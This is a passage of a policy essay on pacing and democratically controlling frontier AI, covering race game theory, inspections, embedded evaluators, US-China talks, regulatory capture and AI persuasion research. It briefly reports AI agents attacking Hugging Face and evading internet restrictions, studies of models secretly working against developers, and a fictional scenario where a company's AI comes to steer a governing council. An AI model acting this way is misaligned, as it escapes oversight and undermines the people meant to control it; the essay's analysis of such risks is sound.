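Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, who want a global citizens' assembly to help set that pace, see a race between companies inside a race between countries. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down, so the race between countries gives the companies an excuse for their own. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, rather than to a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a passing hare, he gets a small meal and everyone loses the stag. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

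Suppose Larkspur and Quillon must each decide whether to race or to pace themselves, meaning to go slowly enough for safety work and public decisions to keep up. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them:

| | Quillon paces | Quillon races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur paces | 4 each | Larkspur 0, Quillon 3 |
| Larkspur races | Larkspur 3, Quillon 0 | 2 each |

If Quillon paces with probability q, Larkspur gets 4q on average from pacing and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Pacing is better for Larkspur if q is above 2/3. Below that, Larkspur should race, even though both companies would get 4 if they both paced and only 2 if they both raced.

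If racing while Quillon paces is worth 5 to Larkspur instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3q. This is more than the 4q it expects from pacing, whatever Quillon does. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and Larkspur has no selfish reason to pace, however much it trusts Quillon.

Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on whether racing against a pacer is worth less than a shared slowdown. If it's worth 3.8, Larkspur needs to be 91% sure that Quillon will pace, and if it's worth 4, Larkspur needs to be certain. Trust is also harder with more players. If the slowdown requires six companies to pace, and each of Larkspur's five rivals has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is only 59%.

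### What a lead is worth

Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether they are right depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a lead is worth 6 if the leader's AI stays under control and 0 if it doesn't. With an even chance of disaster, the lead is worth 3, less than the shared slowdown, and the players are in a stag hunt. With a one in six chance, it's worth 5, more than the slowdown, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Two executives who disagree only about the chance of disaster could therefore disagree about whether to race.

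The lower number has become easier to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The swarm's makers would suffer along with everyone else. A lead might also be brief, because rivals can steal a model, imitate it or catch up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* questions the widespread belief among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins.

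President Trump evidently holds that belief. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he rejected a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He could be right if AI speeds up AI research, because a short lead might then become permanent. It also matters who wins. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for everyone. People who would hate to live under rules that China wrote have good reason to value an American lead, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

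The value of racing also differs from person to person. Quillon's founder would receive most of the wealth and power from winning, but if the AI escaped control, he would suffer about as much as anybody else. Racing might therefore be worth 5 to him and 3 to an ordinary citizen. If citizens could decide, Quillon might become willing to pace, provided it trusted Larkspur. Broader control would then help end the race as well as slow one of the racers. However, this works only if the public cares less about winning than its leaders do, and a frightened or patriotic public may care more.

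### What would reassure a rival

The verification and credible witness that Landemore and Tang call for can change the payoffs as well as build trust. Suppose a lead really is worth 5, but inspectors have a probability d of detecting a racer early. If they do, the other company races too, and both get 2. Racing against a pacer is now worth 5 − 3d on average, which is less than 4 once d exceeds 1/3. At d = 1/2, it's worth 3.5, and the company that kept its promise gets an average of 1 instead of 0. Pacing is again the better choice if the probability that the other company paces is at least 2/3. So inspections that succeed only half the time could turn this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

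The inspectors have to be quick, though. If capabilities double every month, a company that hides a training run for three months may be too far ahead for its rival to respond.

Rival states have accepted close inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, American inspectors were stationed permanently at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Because each side sent its own people, neither had to trust a neutral witness. AI is harder to inspect because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, whereas a missile has to leave the factory on a lorry or a train. The public might trust an assembly of citizens to act as a witness, but the assembly would need technical inspectors whom both sides had helped to choose.

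Broader control can also make a promise easier to believe. If Larkspur's charter required nine outsiders to approve any faster schedule, its chief executive couldn't break his word without several of them knowing. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can send more convincing signals to foreign rivals because voters punish leaders who back down. But voters can also replace the leader who made the promise. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after electing a new president. A pledge to limit the speed of AI development would therefore need to be in a law or treaty that the next government couldn't easily drop, and even then a rival would probably want inspectors.

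### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, the signatories wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A player in a stag hunt, who benefits from cooperating only if the others do too, would ask for something very similar.

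Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought even one or two extra years spent making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

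Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a bad way to pace AI if the aim is to prevent concentrated misuse, because executives would keep getting more capable AI while everybody else's stayed the same.

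The companies have also paused some of their own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for a rival. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, so the pauses are limited evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year while a competitor kept going.

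The promise to admit evaluators has gone further, especially at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up the right to block what the team publishes. It can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, but METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the request.

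Some evaluators are less independent. Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, which it pays directly for the work and with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that testing a finished model could not have caught a problem like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The argument is persuasive, though Apollo hoped to do this kind of work itself.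 Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. He seems right, because OpenAI gives each assessor what it needs for an agreed study, whereas an employee can notice something odd and start asking about it. An executive who wanted to misuse a model would have much less to fear from an agreed study than from someone with an employee's access.

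METR now works inside both of the main American rivals, so if they ever agree to slow down, it could help verify that they do. For now it mainly assesses safety, and the companies haven't given it a shared limit on the pace of development to check. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include such limits, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Until a law or agreement sets a limit, evaluators can tell Larkspur whether Quillon is careful, but Quillon has made no promise to go slowly that they could check.

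### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

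The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, had urged the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development, and IFP wanted them to use the talks to prepare verification measures. The governments' stated aims were more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

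Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This could help preserve one of the oldest checks on leaders, which is that soldiers can refuse orders. But an officer who approves 500 targets an hour is involved without being much of a check, and other countries can't tell from satellite images whether a drone has a human operator.

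Xi and Trump announced nothing that limits how fast China or the United States develops AI. Xi called for coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told other leaders at the same gathering that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

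Those restrictions are part of the difficulty. Amodei wants a slowdown that doesn't let Beijing overtake, and he supports keeping advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper has its own motives, but the complaint makes sense in the two-player model. If both countries pace while chip controls keep China in second place, the outcome might be worth 3 to China instead of 4. Racing against a pacing America is also worth 3, so China would gain nothing by pacing, even if it fully trusted America to do the same. An acceptable offer would probably have to include something China wants, such as more chips in return for inspections. Many American officials would regard that as giving away the lead.

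AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic regulation and extending it abroad later. It argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If that raised the value of pacing alone from 0 to 1, pacing would be the better choice once q exceeds 1/2 instead of 2/3. The United States might still lose its lead, but it would lose less ground than if China's progress were independent of its own.

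### Merging the racers

A government that can't get competing developers to trust each other could merge them into a single project. That project could stop for six months without losing to a domestic competitor, and inspectors and guards would have only one organisation to watch. A merger would also leave fewer chances for an accident. If four developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 34%, compared with 10% for a single, equally careful project.

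Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a national AI project, but such a project would end only the race between companies at home. China would probably respond with its own, and both countries' armies would be more involved than before. Only an international project could end the race between countries. In 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a similar American plan for nuclear energy, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the United States kept the bomb, and tested its own three years later. A country with a lead in AI would be tempted to make its rivals a similar offer, keeping its advantage until the controls were working.

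Merging the developers would also end the competition that lets staff and officials turn to another company. In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine object that whoever ran such a project would control both technological progress and the means of economic production. They compare the promise of a benevolent, temporary concentration of power to the Marxist-Leninist promise that the state would wither away, which ended in Stalin's dictatorship. They would rather use better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks to reduce the dangers that make people want a single project. This is sensible, but defences take years to build, and Drago and Laine themselves expect that one frightening accident could make centralisation popular before the defences are ready.

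In 80,000 Hours' fictional scenario, fear of China leads the US government to merge all American AI development into a single project with a board, a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. The other six members keep their votes, but they rely on the company's models to understand what is happening, so its systems gradually come to steer every major decision.

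A single project could in principle have much broader control than that. Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites, is a partly encouraging precedent. The United States held about 61% of the votes when the organisation started in 1964, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share at 40%. The United States accepted this limit despite its large technological lead. But it had far less to lose than a country leading in AI would, because controlling telephone satellites doesn't let one member overpower the others.

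Member countries would need physical control over the AI as well as votes, because otherwise the country hosting the data centres could ignore a vote and seize the model. One remedy would be to divide the chips among several countries and require keys from, say, five of eight members to run the model. The project would also need outside inspectors, courts that could suspend a use of the model, and a rule that its powers expire unless the members renew them. Secrecy makes all of this harder, and a national project would probably be the most secret. It would be reckless to merge the developers before settling who controls them, because the people in charge might then not need anybody's agreement. Several developers under the same enforceable limits seem safer, as long as verification works well enough to keep them from racing.

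### Which public decides

Even perfect democratic control within one country could leave the rest of the world exposed to disaster. Suppose that winning the race would bring each of 340 million Americans $50,000, but would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that cost everyone on Earth the equivalent of $1 million. The expected cost is $10,000 a person, so each American comes out $40,000 ahead and has reason to vote for racing. Americans gain $17 trillion in total from winning, while the world's 8.2 billion people bear an expected loss of $82 trillion. The voters in this example are well informed and haven't been deceived or bribed, but they don't count the losses of the other 96% of the world's population.

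Giving more people a say thus raises the question of which people:

| Who has control | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Its courts and police can enforce decisions | Foreigners bear risks without having a vote |
| Allied democracies | They control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, and their governments answer to voters | China stays outside and has reason to race |
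| A global body | Rivals and bystanders both take part | It has little power to enforce decisions, and many of its member governments don't answer to their own people |

Amodei would begin with the democracies. The Toda Peace Institute replies that risks on the scale he describes call for wider control. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in capability. It would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in writing testing standards, and would let a body with broader legitimacy than any alliance restrict the most dangerous systems.

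That last proposal would be hard to enforce. The United States and China can each veto a binding resolution of the UN Security Council, and no country could force either of them to open its data centres. Including all governments also wouldn't give all people a say, because a dictator's delegate would speak for millions who never chose him. A global citizens' assembly would avoid the problem of representation, and Tech Policy Press presents one as a counterweight to racing between countries. But even Landemore admits in Noema that there may not be enough time for the full version.

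Different publics can control different decisions. American voters and courts can decide whether the American police may use a hacking model, since most of the people it would be used on live in the United States. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself needs at least the United States and China to take part, because neither will trust a promise it can't check. Other countries can't force those two to slow down, but they could help write the tests and send some of the inspectors. This would make it harder for the two governments to mislead everyone else if they agreed to slow down, or secretly agreed to stop.

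## Could broader control be captured or create new dangers?

Tests might be used to check whether the US and Chinese governments keep a promise, but they would be only as trustworthy as the people running them. The same is true of an assembly, a court or a body with a golden share. Anyone with enough at stake will try to influence whoever can stop them. Even without interference, the public may judge badly, or a reform may give power to somebody worse.

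Capture means that a body meant to check an interest comes to serve it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how rules gradually come to reflect what concentrated industries want, because those industries have more resources than the public and care more about the outcome. Suppose a rule would cost each of six AI companies $2 billion a year and be worth $60 a year to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $15 billion a year and the companies would lose $12 billion. But each company would have reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the rule, while hardly any adult would have reason to spend an afternoon defending it. AI regulation is especially prone to capture because AI changes fast and companies know much more about it than regulators do.

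A company can gain influence by affecting who sits on a body, what it discusses, what its members hear, or what happens to its decisions.

### Who gets chosen

In 2026, AI executives and investors funded efforts to influence which legislators Americans elected. Leading the Future, a political funding network, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. One of its affiliates spent over $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his congressional primary in June. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that the network backed candidates in both parties who opposed a patchwork of state AI rules. It concentrated on primaries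 because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, relaying TechCrunch).

It's less clear how much the money achieved. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation, spent $15 million supporting Bores, so the side that spent less won. At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates reached Congress, but many of them had safe seats. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points, a Republican senator lost despite $4.8 million from groups linked to the industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* reports that Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race.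 Two thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. Voters can evidently punish politicians for being too close to the industry.

However, an industry that mostly wants to prevent new laws doesn't need a majority. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate, so 41 friendly senators can block them. Both funding networks also depend on AI money. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million Public First's political committee had raised by the time of the Scripps report. Anthropic's support for regulation may be sincere, but a legislator who owes her seat to one developer isn't well placed to check that developer.

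A lottery would avoid such debts, but only if the list of residents is complete, the organiser is independent and terms are short. Members should also have to wait a few years before working for a company they have ruled on, because the company could otherwise reward them with a job.

### Who sets the agenda

A company could capture a democratic body by choosing the question it considers, even without choosing its members. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes what developers asked of the US government. OpenAI warned that state rules could slow innovation and weaken national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, although it and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models.

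Overriding state AI laws would prevent fifty legislatures from regulating AI. The Senate refused to do this in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. There is a reasonable case for replacing state rules with a single federal one, since a company that sells nationwide would otherwise have to follow fifty sets of rules, but that doesn't justify abolishing state rules without a replacement.

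Larkspur could similarly restrict a citizens' assembly by asking 100 citizens which police forces should get its hacking model first, without letting them answer "none". To prevent this, a majority of the members must be able to rewrite the question. Some assemblies will then go off topic, but the safeguard is worth that drawback.

### Who briefs the members

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI, then compared types of commenter. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. A small cluster of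 organisations accounted for over half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone don't appear to let commenters capture regulators through information.

That is mildly reassuring about one channel. But citations don't measure influence, and the researchers left out 10,452 mostly short comments, about 80% of them from individuals. A company's real advantage also lies in what it hasn't published, such as test results, usage logs and the abilities of its next model. It may cite little because it doesn't want to disclose much.

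Members of an assembly can't ask about a test they have never heard of, so they need the power to demand documents. A balanced list of witnesses won't help much if only Larkspur can explain what its hacking model does, so a critic of the company needs paid staff, equal speaking time and access to the same files.

### Who carries out the decision, and consultation without power

An institution can also accept a decision and then weaken it, as the French government did with its citizens' proposal on domestic flights. Or it can use the consultation to defend what it already meant to do. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will survive a lawsuit, which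 would mean that public participation made some rules harder to challenge without changing them.

AI companies can gain legitimacy in the same way. OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs, for example, gave nobody a say over the contract worth up to $200 million that the company accepted from the US Department of Defense in 2025. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that extra participation takes a lot of resources and that making existing administrations more democratic would be better. He seems right about consultations on how a chatbot should behave. His argument is weaker for a private company's decision to sell a weapon, because there may be no democratic administration overseeing that decision.

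A company can still learn from consultations that have no power over it, but they do harm if they replace a real check. A simple test is to ask what the company would have had to do if every participant had said no. In a consultation without power, it would have had to do nothing. Having the participants' decision take effect by default changes that. Participants should also be able to meet again afterwards and publish their own verdict, so that the company can't speak for them.

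### AI that out-argues people

A company that can't control the official briefing can still try to persuade members. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. It is a retitled version of the preprint on AI persuasion mentioned earlier, with a follow-up survey added. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and then rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

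| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Choice of issues and paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, including practice with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

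The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at telling which persuaders were making things up.

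In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again in September 2026, typically after ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Neither canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

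This suggests that a single chat in spring matters much less to an election than many chats in the last week. Holding people's attention is also hard. The researchers paid their participants, and most voters won't spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy. But a campaign in a close race doesn't need to hold most voters' attention, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

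Small assemblies are more exposed in one respect, because a company can change the result by persuading fewer people. Suppose a ban on selling hacking models without safeguards needs 60 votes out of 100, and 65 members support it. A company has to persuade only six of them to switch, and it can do so the night before the vote, so the effect has little time to fade. In a referendum with 30 million voters and the same 65% support, it would have to persuade 4.5 million to defeat a simple majority. On the other hand, members of an assembly spend weeks hearing both sides from people they get to know. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI only against strangers, and warn that its advantage may not hold against people the audience already trusts.

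Given the result about speed, an assembly could require every speaker, human or machine, to keep to human length and pace, and could allow time for somebody to check the claims before a vote. The organiser could also keep members' names secret until they have voted, as some courts do with jurors, and require members to report anyone who approaches them privately. These measures would not stop a member from asking a chatbot at home.

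### When the adviser belongs to the company under review

The chatbot may belong to the company that the assembly is reviewing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a contest had equal access to the best models, suppliers could favour one side by choosing which positions a model will argue for.

Subtler methods might work too. Suppose both sides of the debate about Larkspur use Larkspur's own model to prepare, and it gives opponents of a ban 37 good points and supporters 12. All the points are true, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. An auditor could discover the bias by asking the model many times for the best case on each side, with the wording reversed, and comparing the answers.

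Comparing different companies' AI models can reveal a bias that only one company has. If every leading developer would benefit from the same weak rule, their models might all be biased towards it, and comparing them would reveal little. It would then be worth paying human critics with their own staff, even if an AI could write a better speech.

### Voters who judge badly

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to live under high-stakes decisions made by an incompetent electorate, much as a defendant has a right not to be judged by an ignorant or irrational jury. Most voters understandably remain ignorant, because a single vote almost never changes the result. Brennan therefore takes seriously forms of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

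A public that couldn't tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one might ban a tool for designing vaccines and approve one for attacking power stations.

But whoever writes the test can influence who passes. Many of the people who would score highest on a test about frontier AI work for the companies, used to, or would like to. OpenAI's employees knew far more about AI than the public did when they forced the board to take Altman back. Knowledgeable people offer little protection against concentrated misuse if they depend on the person they are supposed to check.

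Another option is to inform voters instead of excluding them. In an assembly of 101 people, if the other 100 are each equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote has about an 8% chance of being decisive. Members therefore have much more reason to read the briefing than voters in a national election do, and the organiser pays them for their time. The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest, since Brennan himself discusses a similar scheme by the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, in which a lottery picks the voters and they study before voting.

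Studying for a few weekends won't make anyone an expert on computer security, so specialists would still have to measure the risks. That gives the specialists considerable power, because a committee that publishes a single number can hide a judgement about values in it. It would be better for each specialist to publish a separate estimate. If nine put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%, members should hear from the tenth before they vote.

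### People who can't vote yet

Voters may understand a risk perfectly well and still leave it to their grandchildren. Some philosophers would therefore redesign institutions to protect people in the distant future, and Schmidt and Barrett (2025) argue that this is compatible with democracy. Gregory and Maheshwari disagree. They think that such institutions would need:

- permanence, so that voters can't abolish them
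- decisions that later majorities can't reverse
- authority based on expertise
- insulation from public pressure
- a rule that future people's interests prevail in a conflict, because there may be so many of them

Gregory and Maheshwari argue that democracy requires nearly the opposite. Officials must regularly seek renewed approval and answer to people alive at the same time, and later majorities can change course. They imagine replacing these features one by one and conclude that the resulting system might still have elections but would no longer be democratic. They accept that the change might be worth making, provided its supporters admit what they are giving up.

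Their argument is strong against a council of experts with permanent power to plan the next thousand years, which would itself be a dangerous concentration of power. It's much weaker against rules that keep later generations free to choose. For example, a law forbidding anyone to give every AI system a permanent set of values would restrict voters in 2027 but leave voters in 2077 with more choices. Preventing a dictatorship also helps people alive today, so it doesn't require ranking the unborn above the living.

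How firmly a rule is entrenched also matters. Gregory and Maheshwari give the example of AI safety rules that only a 90% majority can change. In a legislature of 100, any 11 members could then keep an obsolete rule in force, and a company might be able to afford to buy 11 votes. Under a two-thirds rule, blocking a change would take 34.

Politicians can let weaker arrangements lapse. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills, but it appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. A reasonable compromise would be an advocate for future people who can force a delay and a public debate but can't make the final decision. Assemblies could also ask some members to speak as future residents. In Yahaba, a Japanese town that tried this, groups speaking for the residents of 2060 favoured more ambitious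 long-term plans than groups speaking for themselves.

### Who counts as the public

A dispute among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, shows how hard it can be to decide who should get a vote. In early 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ruined one of the movement's main donors, some critics wanted the community to be making its funding decisions collectively within five years. Much of the money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through Open Philanthropy.

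Moskovitz had considered an earlier version of the idea but gave up because he couldn't work out who should get a vote. Possible criteria included attending a conference, working for certain organisations or donating a set amount. Somebody suggested weighting votes by users' scores on the effective altruism forum, but a group of newcomers could raise one another's scores. Stricter conditions would make a takeover harder but the electorate less representative. Others asked why effective altruists should vote on malaria nets for Kenya when the Kenyans who would sleep under them had a better claim.

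Defenders of the proposal replied, reasonably, that one could start with a small fund and see what happened. Critics answered that even a small experiment would turn an informal movement into a club with official members and start a quarrel about whom to exclude. They also doubted that members selected by lottery would choose better grants than full-time staff. That objection is serious for an organisation meant to spend a donor's money well, but less serious for a body meant to prevent abuse, because such a body can leave most decisions to staff.

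AI companies face the same question about membership. If Larkspur let its "community" of registered users elect a director, and 10,000 of them usually voted, a rival could control the result for $1.1 million by paying 11,000 people $100 each to register and vote. This wouldn't work on a national lottery that fills 100 seats from 250 million adults, because even a million paid supporters would expect to get less than half a seat. Control over a developer should therefore belong to an electorate that exists for other reasons, such as the residents of a country, rather than one the company can define. This would exclude people who live elsewhere, for whom no comparable register exists.

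### Giving everyone a superintelligence

Some people would rather spread the technology than control over it. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties*, a forum post, considers how to do this with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The obvious plan is for somebody to build one and give a copy to everyone. But the builder might decide to keep it, and if attack is easier than defence, any recipient could cause a catastrophe. The post proposes a gradual version to deal with the builder:

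1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent.
2. Improve the technology by a small step, so that the new AI couldn't defeat all the old ones combined.
3. Give everyone the new AI, and repeat.

A developer that refused to share would then risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win. The author gives this gradual plan perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting around the problem of a builder who keeps the AI, and doubts that it helps with dangerous recipients. He prefers an international treaty to pause the development of dangerous AI. He adds that the gradual plan isn't obviously easier than a pause, because it would also need a binding agreement, inspections and a way to shut down anyone who raced ahead.

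A simple calculation shows how small the steps would have to be. Suppose the leader owns 20% of the world's computing power and its new AI gets g times as much out of each chip as everybody else's. The leader outmatches everybody else combined once 0.2g exceeds 0.8, so g must stay below 4. If capability doubled every month, the leader would reach that limit in two months. With 40% of the chips, the limit would be 1.5, and the leader would reach it in about 18 days. These figures optimistically assume that the rest of the world would act together against the leader.

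The author deliberately separates wide access from democratic control because he doesn't want a majority telling everyone how to live. That fear is reasonable for a single AI that carries out whatever most people vote for, but it doesn't count against a veto over spying or sales to armies, which leaves individuals as free as before. The author also wishes people could vote on whether companies may build unsafe AI that improves itself. Such a vote would be a control right that doesn't require giving anyone access to the AI.

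If a model can attack hospitals or design diseases, the people who approve its use should never receive a copy of it.

### Reforms that strengthen the wrong person

As 80,000 Hours warns, closer oversight of companies could help officials seize power. Suppose that Larkspur's chief executive and the president each have a 4% chance of seizing lasting power over ten years. A new law then puts a ministry in charge of the company's models. If this cuts the chief executive's chance to 1% but raises the president's to 9%, the country is in more danger even though the company is under better control. The law should keep control of the models away from ministers. The same law should also limit the government's own use of AI, because a president who already has the models has little reason to accept limits later.

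Publicity could also be harmful. Describing how a small group might seize power could give somebody the idea, and if generals, ministers and executives each believe that another is about to act, any of them might act first. 80,000 Hours recommends less adversarial language and work that would-be autocrats can't easily use, such as audits and transparency, rather than detailed accounts of how to take over. This caution can conflict with democratisation, because people can't demand a veto over something they haven't been told about. But campaigners can explain why a model should require keys from several people without publishing the best way to steal them.

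Publicity also provokes opponents, who may overreach. Opponents targeted Bores because of his AI law, but his defeat mobilised people who wanted stricter rules. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected.

The period between announcing a reform and enforcing it may be the most dangerous. If Larkspur's chief executive learned in January that outsiders would get a veto in December, he would have eleven months to copy the model to a company he owned. A good law would have inspectors in place and freeze transfers of models and chips from the day it was announced.

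### How far design can answer each objection

The objections differ in how much a careful designer can do about them. From the most answerable to the least:

1. **Consultation without power.** A binding rule removes the problem completely. Getting an institution to accept one is a matter of politics.
2. **Proliferation.** People can control a model without possessing it, so this objection mostly applies to spreading access. Keys and secret documents can still leak.
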